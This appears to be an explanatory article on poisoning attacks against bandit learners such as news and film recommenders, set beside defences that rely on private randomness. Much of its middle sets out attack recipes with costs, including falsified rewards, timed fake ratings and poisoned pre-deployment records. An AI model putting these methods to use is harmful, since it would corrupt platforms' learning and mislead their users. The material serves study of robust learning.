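# Attacks on a learning agent's exploration and randomness

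## How a learning agent explores and where its randomness comes from

A learning agent is a program that improves its decisions by acting and observing the results. To do this, it has to explore, which means trying an action to learn its effects even though another action currently looks better. Much of the agent's information about its options comes from these trials, so anyone who interferes with them can change what it learns to do.

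A simple case is a news site's recommender that must choose one of two articles for the top of the page. If it shows article A, it observes whether the reader clicks, but not whether the same reader would have clicked on article B. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) worked on this problem in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, using data from Yahoo's front page. They counted a click as a reward of 1 and anything else as 0, and stressed that an article the recommender doesn't show produces no feedback.

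So the recommender has to judge B from the other times it showed B. If A has had 10,000 readers and B ten, the estimate for B rests on ten people. The data on B is the agent's counterfactual evidence, meaning its evidence about what would happen if it took an action other than the one it now prefers. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, make the same point about a doctor, who observes the effects only of the treatments prescribed, so the doctor's own choices determine what data there will be to learn from.

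### Bandits and regret

Researchers call this kind of problem a bandit, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. The agent has a fixed set of options, called arms, and plays for T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. In the standard version, each arm has its own fixed probability distribution of rewards, which the agent does not know.

Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, sets out the usual measures. Write μ(a) for the average reward of arm a, and μ(best) for the highest average among the arms. The gap of an arm is μ(best) − μ(a), which is what the agent loses on average each time it picks that arm. Regret adds up these losses over all the rounds:

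R(T) = T · μ(best) − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the arms the agent picked. If regret grows in proportion to T, the agent keeps losing at the same rate. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

Foster and Rakhlin give a two-arm example that can be adapted to the recommender. Suppose article A is a sponsored piece that earns the site half a cent each time it is shown, whether or not the reader clicks. Article B earns one cent per click, and three in four readers click on it. The average earnings per showing are then 0.5 cents for A and 0.75 cents for B, so A's gap is 0.25 cents. A recommender that showed A to 10,000 readers in a row would have a regret of 2,500 cents.

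That can easily happen. Suppose a greedy recommender tries each article once and then always shows whichever has the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, the first reader of B does not click. B's average is then 0, while A's stays at 0.5 because A always earns exactly half a cent. The recommender never shows B again, so it never gets the data that would correct its badly wrong estimate of B. Foster and Rakhlin attribute the failure to missing feedback, since the greedy rule would work if the site could see both rewards in every round.

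Good luck on a poor arm can mislead an agent, just as bad luck on a good arm can. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) simulated three arms with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The greedy agent sometimes settled on the worst arm because a couple of early successes put that arm ahead of the two the agent had not yet tried.

### Three ways of exploring

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest fix. With a small probability ε, the agent picks an arm at random, and otherwise it picks the arm with the best average so far. If ε = 0.1, one reader in ten gets an article chosen by coin toss, so one in twenty gets the article that currently looks worse. After the unlucky start described above, it would take about 20 readers on average before B was shown again.

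The recommender keeps tossing coins after it has learned that B is better. A constant ε of 0.1 still sends 500 of every 10,000 readers to A, at a cost of 125 cents. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) notes that a constant rate therefore makes regret grow linearly. The usual remedy is to lower the rate over time. Slivkins gives a schedule in which ε shrinks roughly as the cube root of 1/t, where t is the round number, and regret then grows roughly as t to the power 2/3.

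A faster schedule does better but requires knowing roughly how small the gap might be. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) reports that Auer and colleagues proved that regret grows only with the logarithm of time if ε equals K/(d²t), where K is the number of arms and d is a number below the smallest gap. For the two articles, with d close to 0.25, ε is about 32/t. Between the 10,000th and the 20,000th reader, such a recommender would make only about 22 random choices, and about 11 of them would land on the article that looks worse, so the agent's counterfactual evidence grows very slowly late in its life.

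The upper confidence bound method, UCB, explores without coin tosses. It gives each arm a score that combines the arm's average with a bonus for uncertainty, and it always picks the highest score. In Slivkins's version the score of arm a in round t is

UCBₜ(a) = (average reward of a so far) + √(2 ln T / nₜ(a))

where nₜ(a) is the number of times the agent has picked a. The bonus is large for an arm with few trials and shrinks as the trials accumulate. An arm can therefore win for two reasons: it has paid well, or the agent knows little about it.

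In the unlucky start, with T = 10,000, the bonus after one trial is about 4.29. A scores 0.5 + 4.29 and B scores 0 + 4.29, so the recommender shows A again. That second showing cuts A's bonus to about 3.03 and its score to 3.53. This is below B's 4.29, so B gets its second showing in the fourth round. A rough calculation from the formula gives A a little over 200 of the 10,000 showings, for a regret of about 53 cents. Slivkins proves that UCB's worst-case regret grows roughly as the square root of T, and Foster and Rakhlin show that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

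Thompson sampling comes from a 1933 paper on clinical trials, which was the first paper on bandits. The agent counts the successes S and failures F for each arm. These counts define a probability distribution over the arm's true success rate, Beta(S + 1, F + 1), which narrows as evidence comes in. In each round, the agent draws one success rate from each arm's distribution, picks the arm with the highest draw, and updates that arm's counts with the result.

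Article A's flat half-cent is neither a success nor a failure, but *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a fix. The agent tosses a coin that lands on "success" with probability equal to the reward. After the unlucky start, B has one failure, and A has either one success or one failure, depending on the coin. B's draw beats A's with probability 1/6 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, so overall B has a one-in-three chance of appearing in the next round.

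Thompson sampling differs from epsilon-greedy in how it allocates trials. Russo and colleagues consider an agent that has tried two arms a thousand times each, with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and a third arm only a handful of times, with an estimated rate of 0.4. Epsilon-greedy divides its exploratory trials equally among the arms, although the second is almost certainly worse than the first. Thompson sampling picks the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Thompson sampling's regret is about as low as UCB's.

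The methods differ in their use of random numbers, which matters a lot against an adversary. Epsilon-greedy needs one random number to decide whether to explore and another to choose the arm. Thompson sampling needs at least one per arm in every round. UCB needs none, except perhaps to break ties, so anyone with the formula and the same data can compute its next choice.

### From single choices to sequences

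In reinforcement learning, unlike in a bandit, an action can affect the situations the agent faces later. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For the recommender, the state might be the list of articles a reader has already opened during a visit. Recommending an article with a lurid headline may get a click now but drive the reader away two steps later.

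A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may be random. Many tasks divide into episodes, which are separate runs that end, such as one visit to the site or one game of chess. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the agent's goal as maximizing the expected sum of rewards. A discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, often makes later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth about 0.86.

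The value of an action in a state is the counterpart of an arm's average reward. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action in that state and follows its policy afterwards. If the agent knew these values for the best policy, it could just pick the action with the highest value in each state. To estimate them, it must reach the state, try the action, and see how the rest of the episode turns out. An action can therefore look bad because of something that happened many steps later. Randomly perturbing the agent's actions remains the default way of exploring in this setting, and Foster and Rakhlin think it is still unclear how much it helps in practice to explore more deliberately.

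An agent need not learn from its own current behaviour. Levine and colleagues distinguish three arrangements:

- In the classic online arrangement, the agent learns from data that its present policy has just produced.
- In off-policy learning, it also keeps the data from its earlier policies in a store, and continues to add to it.
- In offline learning, it receives a fixed set of records, which some other policy may have produced, and tries nothing itself until training is over.

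*Residuals-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes offline learning as asking what might have happened if the agent had taken a different action from the one in the records. If the records contain few examples of that action, this counterfactual estimate is unreliable. The agent also cannot check a doubtful entry by trying the action itself.

Past records are much easier to use for testing a recommender when the choices in them were made at random. Li and colleagues tested theirs on more than 33 million recorded events from Yahoo, using traffic in which the site had chosen articles at random, so the records were a fair sample of how readers responded to each article. Their method, which took account of who the reader was, got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that did not. The test assumes that readers arrive independently of one another and that their behaviour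 does not change over time.

### How a computer makes random numbers

A computer's random numbers usually come from a pseudorandom number generator (PRNG), a deterministic program that turns a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) describes the oldest common type, the linear congruential generator, which multiplies the current number by a constant, adds a second constant, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third as the next number.

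A toy generator might multiply its current number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after division by 16. From the seed 7 it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and so on. Anyone who starts with 7 gets the same numbers. The number the generator carries from one step to the next is its internal state. In this toy, each output is also the internal state, so a single output reveals all the later ones.

The state of a real generator is harder to work out from its output. The default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, keeps a 128-bit state, updates it by the same multiply-and-add rule, and scrambles it into a 64-bit output. PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, uses a generator called Philox, which passes a counter through a cipher that Philox's designers weakened to make it faster. Both generators are still deterministic, and as Dahiya and colleagues point out,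 anyone who knows the state can work out the future numbers.

These are ordinary generators, designed to be fast, behave well statistically and let researchers repeat an experiment exactly by reusing a seed. A cryptographic generator must also leave someone who has seen its past outputs with no practical way to predict the next one. Dahiya and colleagues note that cryptographic generators typically mix in physical noise from hardware, so that the output becomes easy to predict only if both the hardware and the program fail. Machine-learning software mostly uses ordinary generators, which is reasonable as long as nobody gains by guessing the numbers.

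In each round, an epsilon-greedy agent draws a number between 0 and 1 from its random number generator and explores if the number is below ε. Anyone who knows the generator's state can predict which rounds will be exploratory.

### How a language model draws a token

Language models use the same mechanism. A model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) separates each step into two processes. The model first computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. A sampling procedure then uses a PRNG to pick one token according to those probabilities. This is like laying the tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and selecting the token at the point the generator picks.

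Temperature controls how spread out this choice is. The procedure raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose there are only two tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. At temperature 1, these probabilities don't change. At 0.5, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, and the likelier token's probability becomes about 0.94. At 2, the odds fall to 2 to 1, and its probability becomes about 0.67. At temperature 0, by convention, the procedure takes the likeliest token, and Beckers describes the model's behaviour there as at least approximately deterministic.

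Many systems also truncate the list of tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities. Truncation removes a long tail of unlikely and often nonsensical tokens, but it also limits exploration during reinforcement learning, because the model's sampled answers are its trials and tokens cut from the list can't be sampled.

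### Where an adversary can interfere

An adversary can interfere with the result of a trial, the random draw, or the environment's response to exploration. The result is the most obvious target. For example, the recommender shows B and the reader clicks, but the attacker deletes the click before it reaches the learning algorithm. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, showed that falsified rewards can redirect a bandit to an arm of the attacker's choice.

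An attacker can interfere with the random draw without changing the rewards. One who can predict the random number generator's output knows in advance which readers will get an article by chance, and Dahiya and colleagues showed that an attacker can also tamper with the random numbers.

The environment's response is harder to recognize as an attack, because every record may be accurate and every coin toss fair. The standard bandit model assumes that an article's average reward doesn't depend on why the recommender shows it. Foster and Rakhlin note that this assumption can fail, since the process that generates the data may change in response to the learner's actions. If a publisher could tell trial showings from ordinary ones, and gave the article a better headline only during trials, the recommender would correctly measure how readers respond to a version of the article that most of them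 will never see.

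## Reward poisoning in bandits

Reward poisoning means changing the rewards a learner observes, or adding false ones, so that it learns what the attacker wants. The attacker usually has a target arm, such as one article on a news site, and wants the learner to choose it almost all the time even though another arm has a higher average reward. This can take few changes because a good bandit algorithm seldom tries an arm that looks worse, so its evidence about that arm comes from a handful of trials. An attacker who falsifies the rewards from those trials can keep the arm looking bad.

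### An attacker between the learner and the world

Jun and colleagues place an attacker between the learner and the world that produces the rewards. In each round the attacker sees the learner's choice and the reward, subtracts some amount (possibly zero), and passes the result to the learner as if it were the original reward. This is called the attack model. In the weaker corruption model, the attacker has to decide how to change a round's rewards before seeing the learner's choice.

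Jun and colleagues think an attacker could realistically alter rewards because large recommenders choose items, collect clicks and update their policies on separate machines. The attacker could change a reward when one program matches clicks to items, or when the matched records are sent to the program that updates the policy.

The attack cost is the total size of the changes to the rewards over T rounds. An attack succeeds if the learner picks the target arm in T − o(T) rounds and the attack cost is o(T), where o(T) is any quantity whose ratio to T goes to zero as T grows. Over a long run, the learner picks the target in nearly every round, while the average change per round shrinks towards zero.

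### Why lowering the rivals is cheap

Suppose first that the attacker knows every arm's true average. Jun and colleagues call this the oracle attack. The attacker never touches the target's rewards. When the learner picks another arm a, the attacker subtracts

μ(a) − μ(target) + margin

or nothing, if that number is negative. The learner now faces a bandit problem in which the target really does look best, by at least the margin. Any algorithm with low regret will settle on it. The attacker pays only when the learner picks something else, which happens less and less often.

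For example, take a recommender with two articles whose rewards average 0.6 and 0.5, and an attacker who wants it to show the second. Whenever the recommender shows the better article, the attacker subtracts 0.15 from the reward, which covers the gap of 0.1 plus a margin of 0.05. The better article then appears to be worth 0.45. The recommender shows each article once, then uses epsilon-greedy with an exploration probability of 2/t in round t. Half of its random choices fall on the better article, so the chance of showing that article at random in round t is 1/t. Over 100,000 rounds, this adds up to between 11 and 12 showings, including the first one.

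The total change is about 11.6 × 0.15, or 1.7 units of reward. As a result, the recommender shows the worse article about 99,988 times and loses nearly 10,000 units.

The attacker could instead leave the better article alone and raise the target's reward from 0.5 to 0.65. That would also make the target look best, but the attacker would have to add 0.15 each time the recommender showed it. Over 99,988 showings, the added reward totals about 15,000. The total is so large because a successful attack gets the target shown in almost every round. In simulations by Jun and colleagues, the total change to rewards grew linearly with the number of rounds when they raised the target's reward, and logarithmically when they lowered the other arm's.

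This calculation is idealised in several ways:

- The attacker knows the true averages, which almost never happens in practice.
- The recommender always picks the target when it isn't exploring. With noisy rewards, a bad start for the target could make the better article look best for a while, and the attacker would pay for each of those showings too.
- The attacker can subtract 0.15 from any reward, although a click is either 0 or 1.
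- The attacker has access to the feedback in every round, and nobody checks the records.

Later work has removed these assumptions one at a time.

### Attacking without knowing the averages

An attacker who doesn't know the arms' average rewards could guess a fixed amount to subtract from every reward except the target arm's. Jun and colleagues proved that this works only if the amount exceeds the largest gap between the target and a better arm. In their simulations with a gap of 1, subtracting 1.2 worked and subtracting 0.8 failed. A cautious attacker would therefore have to guess high and reduce the rewards more than necessary.

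Their own attack estimates the averages from the true rewards that pass through the attacker's hands. When an epsilon-greedy learner tries a rival arm, the attacker lowers that reward just enough to bring the rival's running average below the target's, with an allowance for error that shrinks as data on the target accumulates. With high probability, the learner then picks the target in every round in which it isn't exploring. The attacker cannot prevent the exploratory choices but doesn't need to, because there are so few of them. If the exploration rate falls in proportion to 1/t, the cost grows roughly as

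(sum of the gaps) × log T + σK√(log T)

where K is the number of arms and σ measures the noise in the rewards. In a simulation with two arms, a gap of 0.1 and noise of 0.1, the learner picked the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds. Without the attack, it picked that arm 6 times.

The result for UCB is even more lopsided. In a run of ten million rounds, the attacked learner picked the worse arm in all but two, compared with 156 times without an attack. The attack leaves each arm's first trial alone, so it had only one reward to falsify. One was enough because UCB returns to a neglected arm only when the arm's uncertainty bonus makes up for its poor average, and that bonus grows very slowly. A large early reduction in reward can therefore keep UCB from choosing that arm for the rest of the run. If the attacker knows how long the run will last, the total change it must make to rewards grows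 only as Kσ√(log T), which is less than the oracle attack described above requires.

However, the size of that early reduction is a weakness. Jun and colleagues do not limit how far the attacker can lower a reward, and they acknowledge that bounded or discrete rewards need a separate analysis.

### Learners the attacker knows nothing about

The attacks just described are each tailored to a particular algorithm. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, showed that the attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner uses. Their attacker uses the true rewards to estimate how much higher each other arm's average reward is than the target arm's. Whenever the learner picks one of those other arms, the attacker subtracts that arm's estimate, plus an allowance for error, from the reward. If the learner's regret over T rounds grows only as log T, the attack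 succeeds with high probability, and the total change to the rewards also grows as log T.

The proof relies on the learner's regret guarantee. An algorithm with logarithmic regret picks an inferior arm only about log T times, and the attacker has made every arm except the target inferior. Low regret therefore helps to keep the total change to the rewards small. The general attack works without knowing the algorithm, but in simulations it changed the rewards slightly more in total than the tailored attack against epsilon-greedy, and much more against UCB. The attacker still has to see every choice and reward.

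Liu and Shroff also studied an offline version. A news site might collect clicks all day and update its recommender at night, so an attacker could edit the day's records all at once. Finding the smallest edit that ranks the target arm first is a standard optimization problem for epsilon-greedy and UCB, and a close approximation works for Thompson sampling. They ran 1,000 trials with five arms and 1,000 records each, always targeting the worst arm, and every attack succeeded. But success meant controlling only the next choice after the update, which is much easier than controlling a whole run. Measured by the square root of the sum of squares, the edits were less than 10% of the size of the original rewards for epsilon-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB.

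Ma and Zhou (2023) proved in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* that an attacker can also steer algorithms that make no statistical assumptions about rewards. One such algorithm, Exp3, chooses arms at random with changing probabilities, and its regret grows only as about √T even if an adversary wrote the whole sequence of rewards in advance. The attacker needs to know only how fast the algorithm's regret grows, and can keep every altered reward within the legal range.

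The attacker gives every arm except the target the lowest possible reward whenever the learner picks it. If the target's rewards always exceed that minimum by at least a fixed amount, the total change to the rewards and the number of non-target choices both grow no faster than the learner's regret, which is about √T over T rounds for Exp3. The learner still has low regret on the rewards it sees, but the attacker has altered those rewards.

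The attack is harder if the target can score the minimum, because the attacker can't push a rival any lower. Ma and Zhou's attacker then also has to improve the target's results by a small amount that shrinks over time. Against Exp3, the total change the attacker makes to the results rises to about T^(3/4) over T rounds, or on the order of 30,000 units in a million rounds. Ma and Zhou also proved that no attack that works without knowing the algorithm can make this total grow more slowly.

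These results apply when the learner evaluates each arm separately. In a linear bandit, the learner assumes that each arm's average reward is a weighted sum of the arm's features, so a reward for one arm is also evidence about others. Lowering a rival's rewards can then also lower the learner's estimate of the target. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, proved that this makes some attack goals impossible.

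### Attacks that don't watch the learner

*Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Kumar and Abernethy, 2021) presents an attack that works without seeing which arms the learner picks. It uses the corruption model, in which the attacker sets the rewards of all the arms before the learner chooses. The paper measures the extent of the attack by the number of rounds in which the attacker changes any arm's reward, whether or not the learner picks that arm.

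The attacker first sets every reward to zero, so the learner keeps trying all the arms and gathers false evidence that the best one is worthless. The attacker then gives the maximum reward only to the target arm until it is clearly ahead, and stops interfering. In a simulation of 50,000 rounds, with true average rewards of 0.9 for the best arm and 0.8 for the target, corrupting the first 100 rounds was enough to steer UCB and Thompson sampling to the target, while epsilon-greedy took 300.

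Uncorrupted rewards don't undo the attack on UCB. In the version tested, the bonus for an arm with n trials is √(ln T / n). Suppose the best arm has returned a reward of 0 in all 17 of its trials. Its score is then just its bonus, about 0.80. The target's average reward settles near its true value of 0.8, and its own small bonus brings its score to about 0.81 by the end of the run, still above the best arm's. UCB therefore never tries the best arm again to discover that its average reward is 0.9, and further trials only make its estimate of the target's reward more certain.

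Xu and colleagues proved that the number of corrupted rounds needed against UCB and Thompson sampling grows as K log T / μ², where μ is the target arm's true average reward. Promoting an arm whose average reward is near zero therefore requires corrupting many rounds. More generally, they proved that for every low-regret algorithm whose choices depend only on each arm's average reward and number of trials, there is some problem on which corrupting a vanishing fraction of rounds makes regret grow linearly.

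Exp3 is not such an algorithm, and it withstands this attack. Its random choices protect it from an adversary that has to set the rewards before seeing those choices. UCB lacks this protection because its choices are predictable. Exp3's resistance doesn't contradict Ma and Zhou, because their attacker sees each choice before changing the reward.

### Attacks that a learner might notice

The learners described so far do not check their rewards. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) adds a simple check. After each trial of an arm, the learner computes the arm's average reward so far and a margin of error around it. If all the arm's rewards came from the same distribution, the true average should lie within all of these intervals. The learner raises an alarm if no single value does. The designer can set a limit on the probability of a false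 alarm over the whole run, which was 5% in the experiments.

The test often detected the attack by Jun and colleagues, which leaves an arm's first reward unchanged and sharply lowers the later ones. In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, it detected the attack too early for the attacker to make the agent choose the target arm in most rounds.

A more careful attacker can subtract the same amount from a rival arm's reward every time, starting with the first trial. The falsified rewards then look just like those of a consistently worse arm, so the test can't detect the attack. The exception is the arm the learner tries first, because the attacker leaves its first reward unaltered. If that reward is much higher than the target's true average, the attacker can't later lower that arm's rewards enough without triggering the test.

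A stealthy attack on UCB or epsilon-greedy fails with high probability when the difference exceeds a threshold, but there is an attack that succeeds with high probability when the difference is below it. With ten arms, noise of 0.1 and the 5% limit, the threshold is about 0.36. The attacker's success thus depends partly on luck in the first round. However, Wang and colleagues also constructed low-regret algorithms against which a stealthy attack almost always works.

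They don't say what the learner should do after an alarm. The test also assumes the true averages never change, so a real shift in readers' tastes could set off the alarm.

### False records with legal ratings

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker can overwrite genuine feedback, which is a strong assumption. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody can continually rewrite the ratings that thousands of real customers give to restaurants, but opening fake accounts and posting false reviews is much easier. Their attacker can only add records, each consisting of an arm and a rating within the allowed range, and the learner treats these records like any others. One measure of the resources an attack requires is the number of false records.

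This attacker is weaker in some ways than the one Jun and colleagues described, because the true ratings stay in the data and no single false rating can be extreme. But its fake accounts can rate any restaurant at any time, while the earlier attacker could act only on the arm the learner had just picked.

The attack adds bad ratings to each rival until its average is well below the target's. For UCB, the effect lasts a long time. Suppose a rival's average stays 0.3 below the target's, and its bonus in round t is 1.5√(ln t / n), where n is its number of records. The bonus reaches 0.3 only when ln t equals 0.04n, which takes about a million rounds with 346 records and about a trillion with 692. The attacker can therefore keep a rival out for the rest of the run with a number of false records that grows only as log T, provided the target's average is far enough above the lowest legal rating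 to leave room for the rivals below it.

Zeng and colleagues tested this with MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They drew ten films, reduced the ratings to likes and dislikes, and made the least popular film the target. In runs of a million records, UCB chose the target 99.68% of the time. The few other choices came early, because UCB never chose a rival film again after the first batch of false records against that film. Splitting the records into batches of at most ten, with waiting periods in between, worked equally well.

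The attack depended on timing. When the researchers added the same number of equally bad ratings at random times, UCB chose the target only 0.02% of the time. The number of false records alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much harm they will do.

### False records planted before deployment

A company launching a recommender often starts it with old records so it doesn't have to learn everything from scratch. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, October 2026) considers an attacker who can add false records to this history but loses all access once the system goes live. The false records must again contain valid ratings, and the paper measures the attacker's effort by the number of records added.

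Under these conditions, lowering the rivals' ratings is no longer always enough. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and real viewers nearly always give the target film a 0. The attacker can't push a rival's average below 0, so it has to raise the target's average with false ratings. Let h be the average the target must keep until the end of the run. By then, the target will have about T real ratings near zero, so the attacker needs roughly T × h false ratings of 1.

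The rivals need attention as well. Even with an average of 0, a rival with n records still has UCB's bonus of 3σ√(ln T / n), and this must stay below h. That takes 9σ² ln T / h² records for each of the K − 1 rivals. Ignoring the small number of genuine records in the history, the total is

T × h + 9σ²(K − 1) ln T / h²

A higher h requires more good ratings for the target but fewer bad ratings for the rivals. The total is smallest when the first term is twice the second, so two thirds of the false records should promote the target. With this split, the number of false records grows as T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3). The paper proves that when the target's true average is close enough to the minimum, any attack that makes UCB choose the target in every live round needs at least this many, apart from lower-order terms. If the target's average is well above the minimum, the attacker can go back to lowering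 the rivals' ratings, which takes on the order of K log T false records.

Even near the minimum, an attack needs many false records, although their number grows sublinearly with the number of rounds. For ten films, a million rounds and σ = 0.5, the formula gives about 124,000 false records, or one for every eight rounds. A platform would be much more likely to notice this than the single altered reward that was enough against UCB when rewards had no limits.

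Zeng and colleagues ran this attack on a larger version of MovieLens, counting ratings of at least four stars as likes. The target was *Glitter*, which had 11 likes in 669 ratings, and its rivals were the films with the most ratings. In every repetition, UCB chose *Glitter* in every round after deployment. In a comparison where the attacker stayed active throughout the run but could only lower the rivals' ratings within the legal limits, UCB still chose other films in nearly half of the million rounds.

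### How far the tests are from a live recommender

Both MovieLens tests used real average ratings but simulated the viewers. The researchers gave each film a single probability of being liked and drew every response at random from it, so the viewers had no individual tastes and their opinions never changed. A real recommender chooses among far more than ten films and usually takes into account who is watching. It may also compare accounts or discard suspicious ratings, which the learners in these tests did not do.

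The test of planted records also gave the learner only five genuine records per film. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a larger history could change both how much false data the attack needs and the best way to divide it. More genuine ratings make an average harder to shift, but they also shrink the uncertainty bonus the attacker must overcome. The tests therefore show that the attacks can work against real average ratings, but give little idea of how they would perform on a working platform.

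There is little evidence that anyone has poisoned the rewards of a deployed recommender. The experiments described here were all simulations, and the papers' examples of real manipulation are mostly fake reviews and click fraud. In the most specific case, from research on Amazon that Zeng and colleagues cite, sellers recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in exchange for five-star reviews, sometimes adding a commission. This shows that people will pay to falsify ratings, but not that the reviews changed what a bandit algorithm learned, or even that one was using them.

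The Amazon sellers were also buying praise for their own products, which is usually a harder way to attack a bandit than lowering competitors' rewards. Wang and colleagues' work on stealthy attacks cites a 2020 proof by Feng, Parkes and Xu that UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling are robust to an attacker who cannot lower any rewards. A seller who only buys good reviews may therefore need far more reviews than the logarithmic attack costs suggest.

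## What defences can guarantee, and when private randomness helps

How well a learner can defend itself depends largely on what the adversary knows when it changes a reward. A learner that chooses at random can make the adversary waste most of its effort, but only if the adversary must act before the learner chooses. If the adversary can see the choice first, the learner has to allow for some false data or check some rewards against a trusted source.

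### Three kinds of adversary

Research on bandits distinguishes three main adversaries:

- An oblivious adversary fixes every arm's reward in every round before the first round begins. It may know the learner's algorithm, but it can't react to what the learner does.
- In the corruption model, the adversary acts before each choice, knowing the learner's past choices and the current probability of each arm.
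- In the attack model, the adversary acts after seeing the choice and its reward.

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme introduced the corruption model with click fraud and fake reviews in mind. In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018), they measure corruption as the sum over all rounds of the largest change the adversary makes to any arm's reward in each round, whether or not the learner picks that arm. Here, C′ denotes this total, and C denotes the total in the attack model, which counts only changes to rewards the learner receives. The adversary's budget is an upper limit on C or C′.

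*What You See May Not Be What You Get* (2019) points out that even an oblivious adversary can defeat a learner that never randomises. With two arms, the adversary can work out a deterministic learner's first choice from its algorithm, set that arm's reward to 0 and the other's to 1, and repeat this for each later round. The learner earns nothing in T rounds, yet one of the arms has a reward of 1 in at least half of them. If the learner draws its arms at random, the adversary can't work out this sequence of choices from the algorithm.

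UCB is just as predictable, so even in the corruption model, as Lykouris and colleagues note, the adversary can work out which arm UCB will pull next and change only that arm's reward.

### How random choice makes an adversary waste its budget

Suppose a news site shows article B in a random 1% of 10,000 rounds, and half of all readers would click on it. An adversary wants B to look worthless. In the attack model, it deletes about 50 clicks from the 100 or so rounds in which B appears. In the corruption model, it has to cancel B's click for every reader who would have clicked, because any of them might be shown B. That takes about 5,000 changes, about 4,950 of them in rounds when the site shows a different article.

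Exp3, which favours arms with high estimated rewards, benefits from this effect. When an arm chosen with probability p returns a reward x, Exp3 credits that arm with x/p and the others with zero. Dividing by p makes up for rarely seeing the arm, because the arm receives the credit only with probability p, so its average credit is p · x/p = x.

Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, explain why this estimate is safe in the corruption model but fragile when the adversary sees which arm is drawn. Suppose an arm has a probability of 0.01 and an adversary lowers its reward by 1. If the arm is drawn, its estimated reward falls by 100. In the corruption model, the adversary must act before the draw, and the arm is then drawn only one time in a hundred, so each unit of budget moves the estimate by 1 on average. An adversary that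 sees the draw can use its budget only in rounds when the arm is drawn, so every unit moves the estimate by 100.

Exp3's guarantee bounds regret on the altered rewards. In the corruption model, regret on the true rewards differs from this by at most 2C′, so the true regret is at most on the order of √T + C′. But when nobody interferes, Exp3's guarantee is still on the order of √T, while algorithms designed for unaltered random rewards can achieve regret on the order of log T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14.

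Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, designed BARBAR to keep regret close to UCB's while still using random choice as protection. BARBAR divides the run into epochs of increasing length. At the start of each epoch, it estimates every arm's gap from the previous epoch alone. It draws arms at random with probabilities proportional to 1/gap², so poor arms are still drawn occasionally. An arm that looked bad because of false data is therefore sampled again, and the old false data drops out of the estimates.

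The proof uses the fact that little of the corruption reaches a rarely drawn arm. Suppose an epoch lasts a million rounds, BARBAR draws an arm in 1% of them, and the adversary's changes to that arm's rewards add up to 5,000. In the corruption model, the adversary can't see the draws in advance, so only about 1% of the changes fall in rounds when the arm is drawn, and they shift its average by about 0.005. If the adversary could see the draws, it could concentrate all 5,000 units on the arm's 10,000 trials and shift the average by 0.5.

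BARBAR does not need to know C′. With high probability, it keeps regret to the order of KC′, where K is the number of arms, plus a term that grows roughly as (log T)² and is larger when the gaps are small. This guarantee describes growth rates more than practical performance. With two arms, a million rounds and a 5% chance of failure, the published constants require about 9,000 trials of each arm in the first epoch.

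Random choice can also help when the adversary falsifies something other than rewards. *Learning to Attack* (2026) tested attacks on the context, the information a recommender sees before it chooses. A learner based on Thompson sampling had consistently lower regret than standard methods without random choice, and the paper attributes this to the learner's random choice of arms. This fits the corruption model's logic, because the attacker had to alter the context before the learner drew an arm.

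### Allowing for a known amount of false data

Under the attack model, a learner can instead assume the attacker has a budget C and reject any conclusion that C units of false data could have produced. The simplest version modifies successive elimination, which tries all remaining arms in turn and permanently drops any arm whose average falls too far below the highest.

Take two articles with click rates of 0.8 and 0.5. After N showings of each, ordinary successive elimination drops the one behind if the difference between their averages exceeds

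2√(L / N), where L = ln(2KT/δ)

and δ is the accepted probability of error. With a million rounds and δ = 0.05, L is about 18.2. If both averages sit at their true values, the margin falls below the gap of 0.3 after 809 showings of each article. The site has by then lost about 243 clicks, and from then on it shows only the better article.

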